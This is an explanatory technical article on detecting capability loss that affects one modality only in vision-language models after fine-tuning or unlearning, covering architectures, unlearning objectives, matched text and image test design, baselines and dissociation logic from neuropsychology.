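# Detecting modality-specific capability loss in AI models after fine-tuning or unlearning

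## What does it mean for a model to lose an ability in one modality only?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. Users can ask the same question in text alone or in text about an image. Developers often change a VLM after its initial training, to teach it a new task or to stop it from revealing something it learned, and the change does not always affect both kinds of question equally. A modality-specific loss is a drop in performance that is reliably larger for one modality than for another on questions that ask for the same thing.

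In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first checked that open VLMs could recognise 250 well-known people, landmarks, films and other subjects both by name and from a picture. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about them. In one run, they used only text for this training. When asked for Taylor Swift's place of birth, the model replied that it did not know the exact location. When shown a photograph of her and asked where the person in the image was born, it replied "West Reading", the correct answer that the training should have removed. This is a single illustrative case, and a model trained by a different method answered "I do not know" both times.

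### From question to answer

Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector fits those vectors to a language model, and the language model itself (the language backbone) writes the answer. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, set out the steps for LLaVA, a much-studied open design. With $g$ for the encoder, $P$ for the projector and $f$ for the backbone, an image $X_v$ becomes

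$$H_v = P \cdot g(X_v),$$

a series of vectors in the same space that the language model uses for words. The text of the question becomes its own series $H_t$. The backbone then processes the joined sequence, $f([H_v, H_t])$, and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Qwen2.5-VL, a more recent open family, works in much the same way. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the vectors for its image patches sit in the language model's context like those of any other token. Its successor also feeds features from several layers of the encoder into corresponding layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji and Ren (2026) compare LLaVA-1.5 with two models that connect the image encoder to the language model differently. In InstructBLIP, a small network called a Q-Former condenses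 the image into a few vectors. In IDEFICS, extra layers inside the language model receive the image features through a learned gate.

In the LLaVA design, most weights are used for both text-only questions and questions about pictures. A text-only question passes through only the backbone, while a question about a picture passes through the encoder and projector and then the whole backbone. The backbone holds most of the weights. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes only the encoder and projector, and notes that this updates only a small portion of the parameters.

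Damage to the encoder or projector can therefore hurt only answers about pictures, while damage to the backbone can hurt answers about pictures, answers to questions in words, or both. A loss that affects only questions in words, as with Taylor Swift, is harder to explain, since the photograph runs through the same backbone. The likely explanation is that the vectors for her name and her face enter the backbone with different values, so a change to the weights can alter how one is processed while barely affecting the other.

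Recognition probably takes place partly inside the backbone, so one cannot tell from the architecture diagram alone where a loss occurred. Wang and colleagues assign recognition to the visual parts and factual memory to the backbone, citing Cohen and colleagues, but the experiments of Cohen and colleagues do not fit that division well. They ran LLaVA-7B on pictures of two different subjects and copied the vectors at the image positions from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Up to the middle layers of the backbone, the model named the subject whose vectors they had copied in. The copying stopped making a difference only around layer 20, well past the middle. The identity of the person in the picture therefore reaches the rest of the sequence late.

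### Four failures that produce the same score

Suppose a model gets the photograph question wrong. At least four things could have happened:

- It failed to see. The picture was too blurred, or the encoder too damaged, for the necessary detail to get through.
- It failed to recognise who or what the picture shows, although the detail was there.
- It recognised the subject and failed to recall the fact.
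- It failed to produce an answer that it could have given, for instance because it refused.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separate most of these with a sequence of tests in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. To check recognition, they ask whether the picture shows the right subject, by name, and then repeat the question with three wrong names of the same type. The model passes if it says yes to the right name and no to the other three. They create clear cases of failing to see by taking pictures that the model recognises and degrading them step by step with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution until it no longer recognises them. If the model recognises the subject but still answers a question about it wrongly, they put the name into the question. A correct answer then means that the model has the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. A wrong answer means, as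 far as this test can show, that the model lacks the fact.

In one study, four open VLMs answered questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Depending on the model, they failed to recognize the subject in 9% to 23% of the questions, and in 14% to 21% they answered correctly only when the question named the subject. In about another 37%, they failed even with the name, so missing facts accounted for the largest group of failures.

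Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*. They studied four newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and used another language model to identify, from that reasoning, which subject each one had settled on. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the subject for something else, and 84.9% of those errors went away once the question named the subject. The two studies used different models and questions, and also different standards for recognition. Confirming a supplied name is easier than coming up with it unprompted, so Vo and colleagues' yes/no check will tend to count as recall failures some cases that Min and colleagues would count as recognition failures. Vo and colleagues concede that a subject can pass their check even when the model's representation of it is too coarse to support a factual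 question. They call their labels operational, which seems right.

Seeing and recognising can also be separated more finely than the list suggests. When Min and colleagues inserted an extra general description of the picture into a failing line of reasoning, correct identification rose by 2.1 points. Inserting one telling detail instead, such as the keys that mark a painted figure as Saint Peter, raised it by 13.3 points. The models had mostly seen the scene well enough but missed the detail that identifies it.

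The tests of Vo and colleagues have no category for refusals, which is reasonable for untouched models but a real gap for models trained to forget. In the Taylor Swift example, some of the altered models output "I am not sure" and others named a wrong place, such as Lancaster or Canada. An accuracy score counts all of these answers as forgetting. Yet a model that has learned to decline may be in a very different state from one that now names a wrong place, and testers have to count refusals separately to distinguish the two.

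VLMs answer questions less accurately when a picture identifies the subject than when the text names it, even before fine-tuning or unlearning. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven VLMs and found 84.7% correct answers when the question named the subject, against 42.05% when only the picture identified it. They kept only questions that the model could answer when given both the name and the picture, and whose subject it could identify. This rules out missing knowledge as the explanation, but it also raises the score for named subjects, so the size of the gap is partly due to the selection. Cohen and colleagues selected on identification alone and found smaller gaps, from 17.7 points for LLaVA-7B down to 4.3 for Qwen2-VL. The gap persists in stronger models. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language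 Models* (2026) reports drops of roughly 8 to 28 points from text to pictures, with the largest for GPT-5.2. A low score on pictures is therefore not evidence of a loss unless the same model scored higher before the change.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and unlearning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. For a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$, the model uses

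$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Liu and colleagues use $r = 32$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows that means about 262,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. The cheapness is the main attraction, but the form of the update matters too: it can change the matrix only along 32 directions.

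Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, survey the field and give the ideal as a model statistically close to one that never saw the data in question. Few developers can afford to train that comparison model, so in practice they work with two lists. The forget set $D_f$ holds the items that the model should no longer answer, and the retain set $D_r$ holds items that it should still answer. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

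$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The forgetting term $L_f$ falls as the model stops giving the answers in the forget set, the retaining term $L_r$ stays low while the model still answers the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much $L_r$ counts.

Methods differ mostly in the forgetting term. Below, $x$ is a question, $y$ is its true answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability in the original, frozen model. All averages are over the forget set.

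Gradient ascent (GA) minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is ordinary training with the sign reversed, so each step makes the true answer less probable. Because the logarithm has no lower bound, the formula has no minimum at which training would stop, and a long run can severely damage the model's answers to unrelated questions.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake:

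$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss also lowers the probability of the true answer, but relative to the original model. If $\rho$ is the ratio in the formula, the gradient equals that of GA multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the true answer becomes improbable, so the downward push fades.

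Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a false answer $y'$ as well, say a different town:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

It trains the model to favour the false answer over the true one more than the original model did. Removing the term for $y'$ gives NPO, up to a constant factor.

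Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning on a stock reply $s$, such as "I don't know":

$$L_{\text{RT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(s \mid x)\big].$$

Refusal training pushes the model to decline. Its loss does not include the birthplace, so the training aims directly at the last of the four failures above and may leave the fact stored in the model.

In all of these formulas, the modality enters only through $x$. If every question in the forget set names Taylor Swift, no term refers to her photograph. Whether the model also stops answering from the photograph depends on how much the change to the shared weights happens to affect its processing of images.

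Some researchers want the one-sided result. Wang and colleagues define success as a model that fails the question about the picture and still passes the same question in words, and they write the objective to match:

$$\min_\theta \left(-L^f_{\text{vqa}} + L^f_{\text{qa}} + L^r_{\text{vqa}} + L^r_{\text{qa}}\right).$$

The superscripts mark the forget and retain sets, "vqa" marks questions about a picture, and "qa" marks text-only questions. Only the first term has a minus sign. Other researchers hold that unlearning a person should remove both kinds of knowledge, and this is still disputed.

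Changing the training loss is one of several ways to intervene. Sarwar and colleagues sort methods by where they act: on the data before training, on the weights during training, on the network's structure by pruning or freezing parts of it, on the weights or internal vectors by a direct formula without training, or on the output as the model generates it. They also judge that most multimodal methods are still heuristic and don't guarantee that anything has been removed, so removal has to be confirmed by testing.

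### Why an average misses the loss, and who has to look for it

Suppose a model answers 80% of text-only questions and 80% of picture questions correctly. One change lowers both scores to 60%. Another leaves the text-only score at 80% and lowers the picture score to 40%. On a test with equal numbers of each type, the overall score is 60% after either change. Real test suites are rarely so balanced. If 90% of the questions are text-only, the second change lowers the overall score by 4 points, which a developer could easily attribute to noise, and if all of them are text-only, the score does not change.

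Losing an ability in one modality is a quality-control problem for a developer about to release a fine-tuned model, and sometimes a safety problem. Sarwar and colleagues note that safety or privacy training done in text does not reliably carry over to images or audio, so a good result on written prompts is weak evidence of how the model will handle the same request as an image.

For auditors of deletion requests, what counts as compliance depends on the request. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted, but Liu and colleagues point out that a request may identify the material in one modality while later users ask for it in the other. The outcome that Wang and colleagues aim for may satisfy someone who doesn't want strangers to identify them from a snapshot. It would not satisfy someone who wants their home address deleted, because the model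 would still give the address to anyone who typed their name.

Researchers who study how these models work look for losses in only one modality. If disabling part of a network (a lesion) makes a model worse at answering questions about pictures but not the equivalent questions in text, that is evidence about what the part does, provided the two sets of questions differ only in whether they show the subject or name it.

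## How can the same question be asked in words and in pictures?

A tester who wants two such sets of questions starts from a list of facts. Liu and colleagues take theirs from Wikidata, a free online database, and write each one as a triple $(E, r, o)$ of subject, relation and answer, for instance (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading). From each triple they make two questions:

$$Q_T = G_T(E, r), \qquad Q_M = \big(I_E,\; G_M(E, r)\big).$$

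$G_T$ turns the subject and relation into a question that names the subject. $G_M$ turns them into a question that refers to the subject through an image $I_E$. For example, $G_T$ produces "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?", while $G_M$ pairs a photograph of her with "What is the place of birth of the person in the image?" Both questions have the same relation and the same correct answer, $o$.

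Replacing a subject's name with a picture can still give away the answer or make the question ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues dropped questions about traits visible in a photograph, such as eye colour, but they concede that some clues remain. For example, a model can infer which language an athlete probably speaks from a French national team uniform. "What colour is an apple?" has one expected answer, but "What colour is the object in the image?" has two if an orange lies next to the apple, so Ashok and colleagues used only pictures of a single subject. They also tested the model on each picture question with a meaningless image, such as random pixels, and removed the questions it still answered correctly, since it must have guessed those answers from the wording.

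The two questions also differ in that the text-only version has no image. Ashok and colleagues removed this difference by attaching a meaningless image to the question that names the subject. This precaution may not matter much. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) added plain white images to text questions, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the text-only score.

If a developer has trained the model on pictures, the test needs new ones. Liu and colleagues collected two pictures of each subject, trained on one and tested on the other. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how well unlearning carried over from training examples to unseen examples of the same subjects. In the cases they show, the shortfall was much larger for questions with pictures than for questions in text. A model can learn to fail on one photograph of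 Tokyo Tower and still answer when shown another taken from a different angle. Names vary much less than photographs, although both groups also reworded their questions.

### Asking who it is

*VisualSimpleQA* (2025) pairs each picture question with a self-contained text question and uses the drop in performance from text to picture to grade the model's "visual module". With any matched pair, a drop can occur because the model failed to recognise the subject or because it failed to recall the fact. Testers usually separate these failures by adding a recognition probe, which shows the same picture and asks "Who is this?"

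Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, first asked each model to identify the subject and discarded the picture if it could not, until they had 1,000 usable questions per model. This keeps recognition failures out of the score, but each model is then tested on a different set of questions. When Cohen and colleagues filtered 15,395 subjects this way, 925 remained for LLaVA-7B and 3,143 for Qwen2-VL. For a comparison before and after fine-tuning, the tester should therefore fix the list using the original model and repeat the identification question on the changed one. If the changed model can no longer name Taylor Swift, it either fails to recognize her or declines to name her. If it names her but gets her birthplace wrong, the failure occurs after recognition.

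When scoring the probe, Min and colleagues accept any alias of the right subject, and they separate responses that settle on a different subject from those that settle on none. They also record whether the right name appears anywhere in the response, because a model may output the correct name and then rule it out. Refusals would be counted as "none", so scoring unlearned models requires a fourth category for refusals.

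The probe also needs its own conversation, because once the model has written "Taylor Swift", her name is part of the text it works from and the next question no longer tests the picture alone. Something similar probably happens when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Instructions to reason step by step raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 28% to 43% on Venhoff and colleagues' picture questions, while the text-only model it was built from went from 30% to 35% on the same questions in words. Testers who change the instructions between two measurements can create or erase a gap even if the model's weights stay the same.

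### Captions, printed words and bare pictures

Researchers also cross modalities in other ways, which are not interchangeable. Here is the Taylor Swift item in each form. The first two questions come from Liu and colleagues, and the other wordings are illustrative.

| Form | What the model receives | What a wrong answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?" | Does it lack the fact, or decline to give it? |
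| Text-image | Her photograph and "What is the place of birth of the person in the image?" | Did it fail to recognise her, or to recall the fact? |
| Recognition probe | Her photograph and "Who is this?" | Does it not know her face, or decline to name her? |
| Caption | "A blonde woman sings on a stage. What is her place of birth?" | Could anyone identify her from the caption? |
| Printed words | An image of the sentence "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?" | Did it misread the words? |
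| Image-only | Her photograph and "Describe this image." | Did the prompt call for the fact at all? |

Replacing an image with a caption brings a second model into the test. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) replaced each image with a detailed description by Qwen3.5-9B to check whether language alone could carry what the picture shows. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) split items from VLGuard, a safety dataset, into image-only and text-only versions, using captions to put the images into words. This can work well for a scene or an object, but it mostly doesn't for a person, because the score then depends on how much the captioning model includes. If the caption names Taylor Swift, the tested model no longer has to recognise her and the item becomes an ordinary text-only question, but if it mentions only a blonde woman, the question can't be answered.

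A name printed in an image goes through the vision encoder, but the model only has to read it. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested more than 30 VLMs and found that many did markedly worse on printed text than on the same content as plain text, especially when the print was hard to see. Better text extraction narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models the same content as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. None answered consistently, even after the study controlled for misreading. Colour and resolution affected the results, but font did not.

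Some of the gap between text and image scores may come from how testers make the images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found a much smaller gap on real document pages than on artificially rendered text, and on some of those pages models scored higher than they did on plain text. It attributes most of the gap to models writing out fewer reasoning steps when the question is shown as an image.

Printed words are still useful as a control. When Hua and colleagues replaced natural pictures with images of the corresponding printed words, the gap to plain text shrank substantially, which suggests that most of the loss came from recognising what the pictures showed. If a fine-tuned model fails with the photograph of Taylor Swift but succeeds with an image of her printed name, the encoder and projector still pass on usable information, and the damage is more specific to recognising her.

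Image-only prompts suit items whose whole content is in the picture, such as an unsafe image. They are also a natural way to check recognition, and Liu and colleagues used them to screen their subjects. They are close to useless for testing whether a model knows a person's birthplace, because even a model that knows the answer has no reason to mention West Reading when asked to describe a photograph.

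### The gap before anyone changes the model

The largest set of baseline measurements comes from Hua and colleagues. They took multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a standard text benchmark, and replaced words such as "cards", "aces" and "gas tank" with generated pictures, leaving the rest of each sentence as text. This produced 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures. All 42 models they tested did worse with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 points. The drops ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5.

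Some of the gap comes from the pictures themselves. Two people who looked at a sample of 213 pictures identified the intended concept in 92.0% and 89.2% of them. Each question uses four or five pictures, so unclear ones could account for much of the smallest gaps. The source of the pictures also matters. On 376 questions for which Hua and colleagues had both kinds, photographs retrieved from a dataset produced larger gaps than generated images did.

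The form of the answer can matter even more. Before starting unlearning, Chew and colleagues tested two unmodified models on questions about real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits in three answer formats. The first two formats are scored by accuracy in per cent, and the third, free answers, by word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Answer format | Subject named | Subject shown | Gap |
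|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Choose an option | 79.9 | 74.9 | 5.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fill in the blank | 70.9 | 51.6 | 19.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Free answer | 70.5 | 15.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Choose an option | 86.3 | 88.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Fill in the blank | 78.4 | 82.6 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Free answer | 59.5 | 42.1 | 17.4 |

So Qwen3-VL-8B does better with pictures than with names in two formats and much worse in the third. These scores are for the forget set, the subjects that Chew and colleagues later tried to remove. On the retain set, the subjects they meant to keep, the gap in fill-in-the-blank scores reversed, with names 1.8 points ahead of pictures. Part of the gap on free answers may reflect phrasing, since word overlap penalises correct answers that use unexpected words.

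Keeping only the subjects that pass a recognition check narrows the gap between text-only and text-image accuracy. On the subjects that passed Liu and colleagues' check, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.1% of text-only questions and 82.6% of text-image questions correctly. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B answered 88.0% and 85.9% correctly.

Venhoff and colleagues found that 11 of 14 VLMs recalled facts worse from pictures, but for most of these models the text score comes from the language model that developers built the VLM on, rather than from the VLM itself. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19% from pictures, while its language model scored 30% from text. Some of that difference could be damage from multimodal training that would also lower the VLM's text score. Two Gemma-3 models had no gap, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B beat its language model by 53% to 49%.

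Taking a model's gap between text and image accuracy from a published benchmark and subtracting it as a baseline looks unsafe. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models in four domains that have both a standard written notation and a standard drawn one. The models often did worse on the drawn version, and their answers to the two versions agreed relatively rarely. Hua and colleagues compared the eight models that appear in both studies. Accuracy on the two benchmarks was strongly correlated (0.81 for text and 0.91 for images), but the gaps between text and image accuracy were uncorrelated (−0.03). Eight models is a small sample, but even the answer format can reverse the sign of the gap, so I would not expect a baseline from another benchmark to work.

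Suppose a developer fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B, and it then scores 68% with names and 48% with pictures on Chew and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank questions. Compared with the baseline from before fine-tuning, the named score has fallen by 2.9 points and the picture score by 3.6. Without that baseline, the developer could mistake the 20-point gap between the scores for a loss of visual ability. The two declines differ by only 0.7 points, so the developer would need a statistical test before calling the loss selective.

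### Facts the model never knew

A baseline can also be too low to be useful. If a model never knew where someone was born, it will still fail the question after unlearning, and a tester who looks only at the final score will conclude that the unlearning worked. This happens most easily with invented people, because the model has to learn about them before anyone can test whether it forgets them.

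Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, checked whether fine-tuning had taught LLaVA-1.5-7B about the invented people in two existing benchmarks, FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, before any unlearning. The model had learned little and rarely reproduced exact details such as names and jobs. They then had it complete the sentence "The name of the person in the image is" and averaged the probabilities of the least likely tenth of the tokens in the true name. The average was 0.05% for FIUBench and 0.41% for MLLMU-Bench. It was clearly higher for twenty real public figures whom the original model already knew.

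They also replaced the words that refer to the subject with something irrelevant, then restored the original internal vectors layer by layer to see where the right answer came back. For public figures, restoring the vectors at particular layers brought it back. For people from FIUBench, restoring them had little effect, or scattered effects with no pattern.

Kwon and colleagues blame two features of the benchmarks. The first is too little repetition, since FIUBench has only 20 questions per person. In a trial with a single invented person, the model's recall improved as the researchers raised that number, until signs of overfitting appeared at 180. The second is that the questions always refer to "the person in this image" and never give the name, so the model has to learn the face and the fact at once. Recall was best for both kinds of question when 70% of the training questions gave the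 name alongside the picture.

Their own benchmark, ReMem, applies both lessons to 20 invented people, with 100 images and 100 questions for each. After training on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact answer 91.5% of the time, and 81.3% of the time when the images and wordings were new. Before training, it scored 13.3%, presumably by guessing, so a model that knows nothing about these people can still score above zero.

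All of these questions include a picture, so Kwon and colleagues did not test for modality-specific loss. Their finding is still a serious problem for such tests. A model might have learned an invented person's job from text but never connected it to her face, so that it answers 90% of the questions that name her and 15% of those that show her. If unlearning lowers the first score to 15% and leaves the second unchanged, the result looks exactly like a text-only loss, but the picture score was already too low to fall further.

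The safeguard is to test the model on both versions of every pair before the change and drop any pair in which it answers either version incorrectly. *MLUBench* (2026) reports such a check on its own questions, with almost 100% accuracy for two large Qwen2.5-VL models. Some items pass by luck and will fail on a repeat even with unchanged weights, so it's worth running the original model again on the items that remain.

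### Invented people or real ones?

Using invented people lets the tester control what the model learns about them, because those facts appear nowhere in the original training data. The model from before it was taught the facts also serves as a comparison model that never learned them. The approach is still in use. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) trains six open VLMs on 60 identities and applies every unlearning method to the resulting checkpoints.

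The main objection is that freshly taught facts are too easy to remove. Chew and colleagues compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, using the same NPO settings. Accuracy on the taught material fell sharply within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly. The contrast was weaker when they averaged over eight unlearning methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model. *PULSE* likewise reports that existing methods often succeed in removing taught knowledge but have difficulty removing what a model learned in its original training.

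Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. For a taught fact, a free solution always exists, which is to undo the fine-tuning and return to the original weights $\theta_0$. For a fact already in $\theta_0$, suppose the score on it has to fall by $\gamma$ and can change by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the weights. The weights then have to move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose further that small movements can improve other knowledge at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$, and that a penalty growing with the square of the distance, at a rate set by $\mu$, works against any improvement. Then the loss of other knowledge is at least

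$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$. The quadratic penalty does most of the work here, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption. I find the experiment more persuasive than the proof.

A one-sided loss may come as much from how the tester taught the facts as from the unlearning method. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) taught one model from descriptions and another from images. When it used descriptions to unlearn the facts in the image-taught model, the score on descriptions fell and the score on images barely moved. Unfamiliar faces may also be harder for models to work with from the start. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, found that VLMs match faces and shapes much better when they have names for them.

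Using real subjects avoids the teaching problem but creates others. Outsiders can't know exactly what data the model was trained on, and there is no version of the model trained without those subjects. Facts also go out of date. Cohen and colleagues accept several answers where a spouse or child may have changed, and provide code to rebuild their questions from newer data. Another problem is that nearly all the subjects that pass a recognition probe are famous. A private person who asks for deletion may appear in only a handful of training documents, and a model could store information about that person more as it stores an invented identity than as it stores Taylor Swift.

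Real subjects seem the better default for finding modality-specific losses, because the model learned about them in ordinary training and a tester can check beforehand whether it knows each one by name and by picture. Invented people are worth the extra work when the test requires a comparison with a model that never knew the facts, provided the model that was taught them first passes both the word and picture versions of each question.

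## When does a difference in scores show a selective loss?

Neuropsychologists have faced this question in studying patients with brain damage. In 1988, McCarthy and Warrington described in *Nature* a patient, TOB, who had largely lost the ability to understand the spoken names of living things. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Hodges (1997), in *The relationship between naming and semantic knowledge for different categories in dementia*, explain that the test used living things and man-made objects, each either named aloud or shown in a picture. TOB did significantly worse with the spoken names of living things than in the other three conditions. McCarthy and Warrington took this as evidence that the brain has separate stores of meaning for words and for pictures.

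TOB's results closely resemble those of a VLM that fails on Taylor Swift's name and succeeds on her photograph, and the objections to McCarthy and Warrington's reading apply to VLMs too. According to Lambon Ralph and colleagues, supporters of a single store reply that a picture contains more information about an object than its name does. Shelton and Caramazza (1999), in *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing*, give the example of a picture of a cat. From the eyes, mouth and four legs, a patient could work out that it is a living thing, probably has fur and moves by itself, even without fully understanding the picture. The word "cat" contains no such clues. This reply holds only if TOB's knowledge of living things was also more damaged than his knowledge of objects, since he coped well with the names of objects.

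Shelton and Caramazza also describe a patient whose loss was not selective. K.E. scored between 36% and 47% on a wide variety of tasks, whatever the form of the question or the answer, and most of his errors were related words, such as "lion" for a tiger. Damage to one shared store should produce roughly this pattern.

### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, one change harms ability A and spares ability B. This is weak evidence that A and B depend on different parts, because the test of A may just be harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This does not show that the brain has a separate system for rare words. Shallice calls such a result a resource artefact. Both tasks use the same system, damage leaves less of it available, and performance on the more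 demanding task falls first. Similarly, if a VLM needs its backbone in better condition to recall a person's birthplace from a face than from a name, almost any damage to the backbone will look like a selective loss for pictures.

A double dissociation adds a second change that harms B and spares A. Davies illustrates it with two patients from early memory research. After brain surgery, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both patients, because long-term memory would have to be the harder task for HM and the easier one for KF.

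Davies, following Shallice, shows that different amounts of damage to a single system can make one patient, or one altered model, significantly better at the first of two tasks and another significantly better at the second. Imagine a VLM whose text accuracy withstands mild damage and then collapses, while its image accuracy declines steadily. With light damage it scores 90% on text and 70% on images, and with heavy damage it scores 10% and 20%. The heavily damaged model is worse at both tasks, even though comparing the two scores within each model makes the light damage look specific to images and the heavy damage look specific to text. Two checkpoints from the same training run could give this result.

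Shallice proposed comparing the two patients, or models, on each task. Model A must do significantly better than model B on text, and B significantly better than A on images. As long as extra damage never improves a score, a difference in overall damage can't explain both results, because B would have to be both more and less damaged than A.

Shelton and Caramazza report two patients who come close to it. E.M. got 70 of 120 decisions about meaning right from words and 93 of 120 from pictures. A.B. showed the opposite pattern, with 75 right from pictures, but the score for words is printed both as 80 out of 120 and as 75%, which would be 90. In a test of two proportions, E.M.'s advantage over A.B. on pictures is significant (p ≈ 0.01). A.B.'s advantage on words is significant if the count was 90 (p ≈ 0.006) but not if it was 80 (p ≈ 0.18).

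### Why a crossover does not prove separate modules

Even a clear crossover is compatible with several kinds of system. Davies argues that neuropsychologists infer separate modules because they are the best available explanation of the scores, not because the scores logically imply them. Suppose both tasks use the same two modules, but text questions depend more on one and picture questions more on the other. Partial damage to each module in turn then produces a double dissociation. A system may also produce one without having any relevant modules. In Shallice's example, two people have blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, even though the cells that handle the two positions belong to the same system.

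Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation in an artificial neural network that read words. When he damaged the connections leading in from the written word, the network lost mainly abstract words. When he damaged the connections that help it settle on a meaning, it lost mainly concrete words. However, random damage to either set of connections could produce either result. A researcher who picked one striking case of each kind could therefore report a double dissociation between two random injuries to the same set of connections.

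The cognitive scientist Chater accepts that double dissociation is not a general method for discovering modules, but points out that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence when whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. For example, a loss that affects only questions in words is hard to reconcile with a backbone that processes a name and a face identically from its first layer on.

Inferences from patients also assume what Davies, following the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart, calls subtractivity. Under this assumption, damage can remove or impair components of the system but can't add new ones. Disabling part of a VLM satisfies this assumption by construction. Fine-tuning may not, since a model can learn a new response, such as declining any question that contains a certain name.

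A developer who only wants to know whether fine-tuning hurt one modality more than the other does not need to settle the question of modules. They still need to compare the two losses fairly, which is harder than subtracting percentages.

### Four ways to measure the same loss

Suppose a VLM is tested on four-option questions, and its text accuracy falls from 95% to 85% while its image accuracy falls from 60% to 48%. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy before the change, $a_1$ the accuracy after it, and $c$ the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% here.

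| Measure | Formula | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw drop | $a_0 - a_1$ | 10 points | 12 points |
| Relative drop | $(a_0 - a_1)/a_0$ | 10.5% | 20.0% |
| Chance-corrected drop | $(a_0 - a_1)/(a_0 - c)$ | 14.3% | 34.3% |
| Fall in log-odds | $\ln\frac{a_0}{1-a_0} - \ln\frac{a_1}{1-a_1}$ | 1.21 | 0.49 |

Images lost more by the first three measures, but text lost much more by the fall in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 3.4 on text, from 19:1 to 5.7:1, and by a factor of 1.6 on images, from 1.5:1 to 0.92:1. The error rate also rose proportionally more on text, where it tripled from 5% to 15%, than on images, where it rose by less than a third, from 40% to 52%.

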